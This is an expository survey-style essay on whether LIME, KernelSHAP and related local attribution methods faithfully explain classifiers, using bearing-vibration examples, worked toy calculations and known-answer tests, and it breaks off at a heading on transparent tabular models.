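# Are local explanations faithful? LIME and related methods on engineered, generated and raw inputs

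## What is explained, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A local explanation explains why a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes) gave a particular output for a particular input. Most local explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its part in that prediction. LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used methods, compute attributions post hoc, meaning that they work on a trained classifier without changing it, and they need only its outputs. An attribution is faithful if its numbers agree with what drives the classifier's output. This is hard to check for any classifier, and hard even to state when the inputs are statistics computed from a sensor record, or the record itself.

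A sensor on the housing of a bearing in a factory motor records vibration, and a classifier labels one short window of the recording "faulty". A maintenance engineer who has to decide whether to stop the machine asks why the classifier chose that label. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) studies this problem with quarter-second windows of 16,000 samples, recorded at 64 kHz. The engineer already has a theory of what a fault looks like. If the outer ring is cracked, each ball strikes the crack as it passes, at a frequency determined by the shaft speed and the geometry of the bearing. So the engineer computes the envelope of the signal (the outline of its strength over time) and looks for a peak at that frequency in the envelope's spectrum.

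### The same window in three forms

What the classifier receives may look nothing like that spectrum. Often a person has chosen a few summary numbers in advance. *HUST bearing* (2023), which describes a public set of bearing recordings, gives the formulas for three common ones, where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the samples, $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4}, \qquad \text{crest factor} = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{\text{RMS}}$$

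RMS measures the power of the vibration. Kurtosis and crest factor rise when a mostly quiet signal contains a few sharp spikes. Engineered statistics like these have been the basis of vibration diagnosis for decades, according to *Parametric Generalized Adaptive Moment Features (PG-AMF) for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026). A typical system computes a handful per window; *Feature extraction and classification algorithm, which one is more essential?* (2021) uses ten.

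Alternatively, an algorithm can generate many features automatically. It might compute the signal's correlation with itself at fifty different delays and the sizes of several hundred Fourier coefficients, or a neural network might learn to compress the window into a list of useful numbers. Some of these features have a formula one could write down, but few have a meaning that the engineer would recognise.

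Or the classifier, usually a neural network, receives the raw signal: all 16,000 samples, in order.

Let $s$ be the record, $\varphi$ the step that computes features from it, and $f$ the classifier. The two steps together make up the pipeline, and its prediction is $f(\varphi(s))$. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) also divides machine-learning applications into feature extraction and a downstream model. The step $\varphi$ turns 16,000 numbers into three when it computes the statistics above, but it does almost nothing when the classifier uses raw signals. Decker and colleagues only rescaled each window to lie between −1 and 1.

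### Asking $f$ why, and asking the pipeline why

Many attribution methods work by intervention: alter part of the input and see how far the output moves. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write the basic form as

$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is a component of the input (one feature, or a group of them) and $x \setminus S_j$ is the input after some fixed rule has altered that component. The formula leaves open what $x$ is. It could be $\varphi(s)$, in which case the question concerns $f$ alone, or it could be $s$, with $f(\varphi(\cdot))$ in place of $f$, and then the question concerns the whole pipeline.

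A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a window has 100 samples, of which 99 are +1 or −1 in about equal numbers and one is a spike of 10. The classifier receives the RMS, kurtosis and crest factor, but its only rule is "faulty if the crest factor exceeds 5". The RMS is 1.41 and the crest factor is 7.1, so the classifier labels the window "faulty".

An explanation of $f$ attributes its output entirely to the crest factor. RMS and kurtosis correctly get zero, since changing either column alone changes nothing. An explanation of the whole pipeline uses the samples as features. Flattening the spike to 1 lowers the crest factor to 1 and flips the label, so the spike counts towards "faulty". Halving the other 99 samples raises the crest factor to about 9, so the background vibration counts against "faulty". The zero for RMS is correct for $f$, but it would be wrong to conclude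 that the strength of the vibration doesn't matter to the pipeline, because that strength is the denominator of the crest factor.

The same window illustrates a hazard of intervening on $\varphi(s)$. Suppose a method tests the role of kurtosis by changing it from about 25 to 1 and leaving the crest factor at 7.1. A kurtosis of 1 requires every sample to lie equally far from the mean, which limits the crest factor to about 1.4. The method has therefore queried the classifier on an input that no real record could produce, and the attribution will include $f$'s output there.

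None of the three statistics depends on the order of the samples, so shuffling the samples within a window leaves the prediction unchanged. A faithful explanation of this pipeline therefore cannot attribute the prediction to the rhythm of the ball strikes, which is what the engineer looks for. An attribution to samples, drawn as coloured bands along a time axis, could easily lead the engineer to believe that the rhythm influenced the prediction.

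### Explanation spaces

The explanation space is the set of features that the explanation assigns numbers to, and it may differ from the classifier's input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, made this distinction part of the method. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words.

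For time series, Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, give a simple recipe. Choose any reversible transformation $F$, such as the Fourier transform, which re-expresses a signal as a set of frequencies. Let $M$ be a classifier trained on the raw signal, and define a new one that undoes the transformation before calling the old:

$$M'(z) = M(F^{-1}(z)), \qquad z = F(s)$$

$M'$ and $M$ produce the same output on any signal, so no retraining is needed, but an attribution method applied to $M'$ assigns its scores to frequencies. Decker and colleagues did this for the envelope spectrum. The envelope alone does not determine the signal, so they kept the missing part (the phase) as a residual, held it fixed, and computed attributions for the rest. The engineer then gets an explanation in terms of strike frequencies for a classifier that takes samples as input.

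The recipe requires $F^{-1}$, but engineered statistics have no inverse because countless windows share the same three values. One can still alter samples and recompute $\varphi$, but a change such as "kurtosis 3 instead of 25" does not determine a single window.

Similarly, *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a software system of the same name that translates explanations of tabular data between feature spaces. For example, it can restate a "median income" of 1.23 in a house-price explanation as $34,231. If the model's developers split a category into several yes/no columns, the system adds the columns' contributions together. But a step that aggregates features may not be reversible for attributions, in which case Pyreal has to stop converting at that step.

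Papers disagree about how much a better explanation space helps. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that even a plain regression can be unintelligible to readers if the columns mean nothing to them. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) objects that one still has to run an attribution method in the new space, where a highlighted position may again fail to capture the feature the network uses. Both points seem right. A readable space makes an attribution easier to understand but does not by itself make the numbers correct.

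### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that really determine the label from the features that influence the model's prediction, either of which could be called "the right answer". Faithfulness concerns the second, whether or not the model has learned anything sensible. Suppose every cracked bearing in the training data came from one test rig with an electrical hum, and the classifier learned to detect the hum. A faithful explanation would attribute the prediction to the hum. An engineer would think the explanation was wrong, but the fault would be in the classifier.

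Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no explanation can be completely faithful, because one that matched the classifier everywhere would equal the classifier, and nobody would need the original. She adds that if explanations are right nine times in ten, the user cannot tell which ones are wrong, and she recommends using models that people can read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations are approximations and lose information, but they conclude that researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful and ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and in which regions of the input space.

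Rudin's argument from completeness is weaker against attributions than against explanations that try to copy the whole classifier. An attribution concerns one prediction, and it can be exactly right about that prediction (as with the crest factor above) without reproducing the rest of the classifier's behavior. The worry about explanations that are right nine times in ten still applies, because a graded notion of faithfulness only helps someone who can find out how faithful a particular explanation is.

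Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, try to turn the idea into probabilities. Their "consistency" is the chance that another instance with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

Their "sufficiency" is the chance that another instance gets the same prediction if the explanation *applies* to it, regardless of which explanation the method would give that instance. This suits rules, because anyone can check whether "crest factor above 5" holds for a new window. It is much less clear when a list of weights applies to another window, so they consider only consistency for LIME and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP). SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant, so one can recover the prediction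 from them. But consistency is a weak requirement. A method that always assigned that whole sum to the first column of the table would also be perfectly consistent, yet unfaithful nearly everywhere.

### What people mistake for it

Plausibility is how sensible an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that user studies can measure plausibility. They cannot measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg explain, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An attribution that puts its weight on the ball-strike frequency will satisfy the bearing engineer even if the classifier responds only to loudness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing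 but false account of how the model reached it. They think this may be the worst case, presumably worse than no explanation.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words, and would do better at their task, but they would learn nothing true about what the model used to make its predictions.

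Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone runs the method again or changes the input slightly. LIME is known to be unstable, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants, lists repeated runs, sampling and small changes in the data among the causes. Large changes count against an explanation if we assume that a classifier which gives similar outputs for similar inputs is treating them similarly. Stability is much weaker evidence in an explanation's favor, because a program that printed "kurtosis 0.8, RMS 0.2" for every window would be perfectly stable. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that supposedly matter, which tend to highlight edges whatever the class. She shows a photograph whose map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

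LIME makes many altered copies of the instance, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs. The coefficients of this model, called the surrogate, are the attribution. Local fit is how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

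An explanation model can reproduce a classifier's outputs well and still misdescribe how the classifier computes them. Rudin considers a classifier that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never receives race. Both correlate with race in the US data she discusses, so a rule based on race could match the predictions fairly accurately. The explanation "because they are black" would then summarize the outputs well, even though the classifier never used race. Race can stand in for age and record only if the three are correlated in the data used to fit the explanation. LIME usually varies the columns of a table independently, which removes the correlation but creates impossible inputs.

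Ribeiro and colleagues give another example where their own method fails. They write that no list of present and absent image patches can explain a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". A high $R^2$ would not reveal this problem. If the "retro" score falls in proportion to the area that LIME greys out, a linear surrogate fits perfectly and gives every patch a weight in proportion to its size, but the weights do not show that the colour was the reason.

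"Fidelity" and "faithfulness" refer to different quantities in different papers. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for "local fidelity", meaning that the explanation corresponds to how the model behaves near the instance, but propose to estimate it from the altered copies, which is local fit. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) defines faithfulness as agreement between the two models' predictions. Rezaei and Liu compute a "faithfulness" score as the share of instances whose predicted class flips when they replace the highly attributed features with a default value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, yet criticise fidelity scores that only compare outputs. Some researchers distinguish more clearly between "external fidelity", which is agreement of outputs, and "internal fidelity", which is agreement with the model's computation. A reader who sees a reported fidelity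 of 0.95 has to find the formula before drawing any conclusion about features. Clearer terms would not settle how to validate faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open problem, because researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

### Why it matters

People use explanations to contest decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she must receive a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" that lets her understand which of her personal data the system used and how, and challenge the result. The Austrian court that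 referred the case had noticed that the information she received showed a very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to the refusal. Nobody can use an explanation like that to challenge a decision, even if it is easy to read. On a plain reading, the Court's test also concerns the pipeline, because personal data are the record $s$, and an attribution to some derived score covers only $f$. The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome, which is an intervention on $s$.

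Developers and auditors also use attributions to inspect classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. Such a leak is very hard to notice in the raw data but easy to notice if the ID appears in an explanation. If the ID is missing from the explanation, auditors can conclude that the classifier didn't use it, but only if the method would have shown the ID had the classifier used it.

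## How LIME and KernelSHAP compute an attribution

Whether a leaked patient ID would show up in an explanation depends on how the method alters the input and how it uses the classifier's outputs. LIME and KernelSHAP both use weighted least squares to fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the instance. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general scheme for approximating a function locally, in which one chooses a simple model, perturbations and a loss. But LIME and KernelSHAP weight the altered copies differently, and that difference alone gives their attributions different meanings.

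### LIME step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an instance $x$ as the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For each altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which components of the explanation space are unchanged from the instance, and $z$ is the same copy in the form that the classifier reads. The weight $\pi_x(z)$, called the kernel, falls as the distance $D$ from the instance grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations.

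The first step is to choose the explanation space, which depends entirely on the input representation. Its components are the words in the document for text, and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, found by a segmentation algorithm, for images. For tables, LIME by default cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, and each component is whether the value lies in the same bin as the instance's. If a quarter of the training windows had a crest factor above 5.5, the explanation of a window with a crest factor of 7.1 would contain the item "crest factor above 5.5".

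The official LIME package has no comparable default for signals. Its only class for sequences is for recurrent neural networks and treats every time step as a separate column, so a vibration window of 16,000 samples becomes a table row with 16,000 binned entries. Researchers who apply LIME to signals usually write a variant that cuts the signal into segments and switches whole segments on and off.

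LIME then perturbs text and images by randomly choosing how many components to keep and which ones. For tables, it draws one of the four bins for each column with equal probability, independently of the other columns.

Next, each list of ones and zeros has to become an input the classifier can read, and the method depends on the type of data. Deleting a word from a document or greying out a patch of an image gives one specific new input. A bin covers a range of values, so LIME draws a random number from a normal curve fitted to the training values in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) identify this draw as a source of randomness that text and images do not have. They point out that sampling actual values first and binning them afterwards would avoid it, provided that the sampling stays close to the instance. Signal segments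 have no natural equivalent of deletion, so something has to replace the missing part. The survey by Knab and colleagues cites work on time series which found that the choice of replacement strongly affects the result.

The classifier then labels the copies. LIME uses the probability of one class at a time, so a classifier with five classes can have five different explanations for the same instance. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes. If the explanation covers a whole pipeline, the pipeline must also recompute the features for every copy.

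LIME weights the copies by their distance from the instance. For binned tables, this distance depends only on how many of a copy's values fall outside the instance's bins. A copy whose values have barely changed can therefore count as distant if those values crossed a bin boundary.

LIME's last step is to fit a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues select at most $K$ components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the model by ordinary least squares. The LIME package first selects components, ten by default for tables and text, and then fits them with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing them. This limit hardly affects the explanation of a classifier that uses ten engineered statistics. With several hundred generated features, it leaves out nearly all of them, so a feature may be missing from the explanation because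 ten others had larger scores.

The last step is to read the coefficients. Sokol and colleagues explain that a coefficient for "$x_1$ between 2 and 7" describes the effect of lying in that range compared with lying outside it, not the change in output per unit of $x_1$. The package also returns the surrogate's $R^2$ and its prediction for the instance, which users can compare with the classifier's prediction.

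| Input | Component | Switched off by | Default width | Default copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with $d$ columns | value in the instance's quartile bin | drawing a value from another bin | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 5,000 |
| Text | word | deleting it wherever it occurs | 25 | 5,000 |
| Image | patch | a grey or other neutral fill | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| Signal | segment, in most variants | a stand-in chosen by the variant | set by the variant | set by the variant |

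The text module has an alternative setting for classifiers that use word order. It replaces a word with a placeholder and treats each position separately, so a word can matter at its first occurrence but not its second.

### What counts as local

The kernel width partly determines what the explanation is about. Suppose a classifier has a single input $x$ and outputs 1 when $x$ is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output at $x=4$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit a line to the raw values without bins.

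If the altered copies are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, all with equal weight, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.2 and the mean of $x$ is 4, so the slope is

$$\frac{\sum (x-4)(f(x)-0.2)}{\sum (x-4)^2}=\frac{2}{10}=0.2$$

The fitted line accounts for half the variance in the outputs, so $R^2$ is 0.5. If the copies are only 3, 4 and 5, all three outputs are 0 and so is the slope. $R^2$ is then undefined, because the outputs do not vary.

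Both answers are correct, but for different neighbourhoods. Between 2 and 6, larger values go with the output 1, and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.2. Between 3 and 5, the classifier's output doesn't change with its input, so the slope is 0. A reader can't interpret either slope without knowing which neighbourhood it came from.

Changing the kernel's width moves the slope smoothly between these cases. With Ribeiro and colleagues' kernel on the five points, the slope is $1/(4+e^{3/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width. The same classifier therefore gets a slope of 0.16 at a width of 2, 0.04 at a width of 1, and about 0.000006 at a width of 0.5.

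How local is the default, then? Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the package's implementation for tables and write its weights as

$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of columns in which the copy has left the instance's bin and $\nu$ is the width. (The exponent has a factor of 2 that the original kernel lacks, so widths from different papers are not directly comparable.) At the default $\nu=0.75\sqrt{d}$, a copy that has left the instance's bin in every single column still gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. A typical copy, which has left it in three quarters of the columns, gets 0.51. Copies that stay in all the instance's bins get 1, but with ten columns only about one copy in a million does so. In practice, then, the default surrogate describes the classifier over the whole range of the training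 data, with a mild preference for the instance's surroundings.

People disagree about whether this is a fault. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that such a width cannot count as truly local. Garreau and von Luxburg call the default satisfying and recommend large widths, because the coefficients shrink towards zero with a narrow kernel and LIME needs far more copies to give a steady answer. I think both are right about the facts, and that the default gives steadier results because it covers a wider region than the word "local" suggests.

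### What Garreau and von Luxburg proved

With enough copies, LIME's coefficients for tables settle on fixed values, and Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for them. It is simplest when the kernel is wide. The coefficient of column $j$ then approaches

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid b_j=b_j^{*}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $b_j$ is the bin of a random copy and $b_j^{*}$ is the instance's bin. This equals the classifier's average output when column $j$ lies in the instance's bin, minus its average output when column $j$ lies in any other bin.

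If the top quartile of the training data is exactly the part above 5, the step function's average output is 0 in the instance's bin and 1/3 over the other three bins, so the formula gives a coefficient of −1/3. The straight line had a slope of +0.2. The signs differ because the slope describes how the output changes as $x$ increases, while the binned coefficient compares the output near 4 with the output elsewhere.

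Several of LIME's proven properties are reassuring. If the classifier doesn't use a column, that column's LIME coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. This holds even if the column is correlated with one the classifier uses, because LIME draws the columns independently. If the classifier adds up separate contributions from its columns, each LIME coefficient depends only on its own column's contribution. If the classifier is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the classifier's coefficient for that column.

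The converse of the first property is false, because LIME can give a column a zero coefficient even when the classifier uses it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed this in *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis with slightly simplified weights that depend on the distance between actual values instead of the number of changed bins. Their classifier computed $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignored eight other columns. At a width of 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a coefficient of about 11.4, $x_2$ about −4.1, and the other columns zero. LIME thus found the right columns, but their coefficients differed nearly threefold in size, while the classifier's were equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ fell to zero but that of $x_1$ did not.

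A single column is enough to see why. For a linear classifier, the coefficient is the slope times a difference: the average value of the copies inside the instance's bin, minus the average value of those outside it. The kernel pulls the centre of the weighted copies away from the column's mean $\mu$ and towards the instance's value $\xi$, and a narrower kernel pulls harder. At one particular width the centre reaches the midpoint $m$ of the bin. The copies inside and outside then have the same average, and the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. With $s$ for the column's standard deviation, the paper's condition amounts to

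$$\nu^2=s^2\,\frac{\xi-m}{m-\mu}$$

which has a solution whenever the midpoint lies between the mean and the instance. For a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to about 0.67. An instance at 0.5 loses its coefficient at a width of 0.69. Below that width the sign is wrong, so that a column which raises the output appears to lower it.

The package's actual weights avoid this problem. Garreau and von Luxburg's later analysis shows that for a linear classifier the default coefficients don't depend on the width, although some choices of the number of bins can still make a coefficient zero. For other classifiers the width does matter. They trained a kernel regressor, a smooth non-linear model, on wine measurements, and one column's coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

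Given these results, a LIME coefficient clearly larger than the sampling noise shows that the classifier responds to that column somewhere in the region LIME sampled, which may include impossible inputs. A coefficient near zero is less informative, because the classifier may ignore the column or the effects inside and outside the bin may happen to balance.

The theory for other kinds of input is similar. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, with a wide kernel, a patch gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher when the patch is present. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds good agreement between theory and experiment on linear models when the kernel is wide, but doubtful agreement when it is narrow.

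### Variants of LIME

Knab and colleagues sort several dozen LIME variants by the step they change. Some change the explanation space. TS-MULE and LIMESegment cut time series into segments, SoundLIME divides audio by time, frequency or both, and audioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals and drums.

A larger group of LIME variants changes the sampling. DLIME replaces random copies with real training records found by clustering, which removes one cause of instability. CALIME generates copies that respect causal relations between the columns. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws more copies where the weights are high and doesn't have to down-weight the others afterwards.

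Other variants change the weights or the surrogate instead of the copies. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against local fit. LIMEtree fits a regression tree, and QLIME fits a quadratic function. Anchors, by LIME's original developers, returns if-then rules instead of coefficients.

Shrestha and colleagues propose HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. It draws copies from a ball around the instance, with a density that follows the kernel, and fits a piecewise-linear model whose slope can change where the classifier's does. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier variant that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear surrogate. They measured the root mean squared error between the surrogate's outputs and the classifier's across five tables, three types of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, HF-LIME's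 error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. For a random forest on the wine data at the default width, the errors were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME.

LEMON alone cut LIME's error by 47%, so most of the gain seems to come from the sampling. Part of it also comes from the test, because Shrestha and colleagues measured the error on new points from the ball, where LEMON and HF-LIME had fitted their surrogates and LIME had not. LIME's error reached 0.985 for a neural network on the breast cancer data, although a surrogate that always output 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5. In that case, LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. The error measures local fit, not whether the attributions identify the right features.

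*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses the surrogate to describe the decision boundary near the instance. It starts from nearby points and pushes each one just far enough to change the predicted class, then back just far enough to restore it. The resulting pairs lie on either side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them becomes the explanation. Across six data sets and three network designs, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations. When explaining the step function at $x=4$, it would place its pairs around 5 and report that $x$ matters, whereas a narrow LIME reports zero. ABLE's answer is useful to someone who wants to know what would change the decision, but it doesn't describe how the classifier behaves near 4.

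The best LIME variant is hard to identify. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the variants, and many of the papers introducing them compare their method only with the original LIME.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME's developers chose its kernel and penalty by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee instead derive the weights from properties that an attribution ought to have.

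The idea comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's expected output when only the features in $S$ have the instance's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

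The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins a group $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 (faulty) for a bearing window if the crest factor exceeds 5 and the RMS exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance has a crest factor of 7.1 and an RMS of 1.41, so its output is 1. The baseline is a quiet window with a crest factor of 3 and an RMS of 0.5, so its output is 0. Replacing just one of the baseline's values with the instance's leaves the output at 0. If the crest factor is replaced first, the output doesn't change, and if it is replaced second, the output changes from 0 to 1. The crest factor's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.5, and the RMS also gets 0.5.

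The two values add up to 1, which is the prediction minus the output for the comparison window. Shapley values always have this property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\sum_i \phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

LIME's coefficients need not add up in this way. With the same four combinations weighted equally, LIME would also give each feature 0.5, but its intercept would be −0.25, so the surrogate would predict 0.75 for an instance whose true output is 1. With a very narrow kernel, each coefficient would approach 1, because removing either feature alone changes the output from 1 to 0, so LIME would give both features full credit instead of splitting it between them as Shapley values do.

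Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a feature absent from the instance gets an attribution of zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every group of other features. The attributions are unique only for a given definition of an absent feature, which the theorem doesn't specify.

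According to the SHAP package's documentation, KernelSHAP simulates a missing feature by substituting the values that feature takes in a background data set, which the user supplies. The choice of background data can change the attribution. Suppose the simpler classifier, which uses only whether the crest factor exceeds 5, labels a window faulty. If the background contains only windows from healthy machines, all below 5, the crest factor gets an attribution of 1. If half of the background windows are above 5, it gets 0.5. If all of them are, it gets 0, because the classifier's output for the background windows is the same as for the window being explained.

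Lundberg and Lee's definition averages only over inputs compatible with the known features. KernelSHAP instead assumes that the features are independent, so it combines the instance's crest factor with another window's kurtosis. Like LIME, it can therefore query the classifier on impossible inputs.

To avoid computing the sum directly, KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for different groups of features. A group that keeps $k$ of the $M$ features gets the weight

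$$\pi=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

KernelSHAP gives infinite weight to the full group and the empty one, which forces the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for those two groups. The weights are also symmetric. With 15 features, a group that keeps only one has the same weight as a group that keeps 14, and about 1,700 times the weight of a group that keeps seven. LIME's kernel always gives more weight to copies that resemble the instance, but KernelSHAP gives copies that share almost nothing with the instance as much weight as copies that nearly match it. Its results are local because they concern one prediction, but they do not describe the classifier's behaviour in a small region.

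For a linear classifier with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its value in the instance minus its average value, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. A feature at its average therefore gets zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it. On the step function, with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as the background, the attribution at $x=4$ is $0-0.2=-0.2$.

Whether KernelSHAP computes exact values or estimates depends on the number of features. $M$ features form $2^M$ groups, and by default the package evaluates up to $2M+2048$ of them. That covers every group for up to eleven features, so for a classifier with ten engineered statistics as input, the values are exact for the chosen background. For a raw window of 16,000 samples, the package evaluates only 34,048 of the $2^{16000}$ groups, so the values are estimates.

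Since version 0.47.0, the package also keeps only ten features by default and sets the attributions of the others to zero. The attributions must still add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, so those of the ten remaining features include whatever the others contributed. If the leaked patient ID ranks eleventh among several hundred columns, its attribution is zero. One setting raises the limit, but the person reading the explanation has to know that it exists.

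## Testing an explanation against a known answer

A tester can check whether LIME or KernelSHAP would expose a leaked patient ID by building a classifier that certainly uses the ID and seeing whether the ID appears in the explanations of its predictions. In a known-answer test like this, the tester writes a classifier by hand, or trains one simple enough to read, and works out which features it uses for each instance. The attribution method queries this classifier like any other, and the tester compares the attribution with those features.

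DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists precision, recall and error measures among the scores for such comparisons. If $T$ is the set of features that the classifier used for an instance and $E$ is the set that the explanation reports, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|T|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap E|}{|E|}$$

Researchers often compare whole rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. It is the number of feature pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

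Suppose a bearing classifier receives ten statistics and uses only the crest factor and the RMS. An explanation that reports the crest factor, the kurtosis and the mean has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/3. One that reports all ten has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, whatever scores it gives them. Recall therefore means little unless the explanation is much shorter than the feature list.

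### The 2016 test of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a known-answer test of LIME on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, keeping 400 of each for testing. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones, limiting both kinds of classifier to at most ten words per review. LIME reported ten words for each review, based on 15,000 altered copies of that review. It recovered over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

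They also tested a greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

This was close to the easiest possible case for LIME. The classifiers use the presence or absence of words as input, as LIME's explanations of text do, so deleting a word from a review produces exactly the input the classifier would receive for the shorter review. A logistic regression adds up one weight per word and converts the sum to a probability, so a linear surrogate already has nearly the right form.

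The scoring was lenient too. If a tree used four words, LIME could also report six irrelevant ones without lowering its score, and recall does not measure the sign or order of the attributions. The result is good evidence that LIME can pick out the relevant words when a classifier uses few of them. It provides very little evidence about a classifier whose inputs are ten engineered statistics, because any ten-feature explanation would have perfect recall.

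### Transparent models on tables

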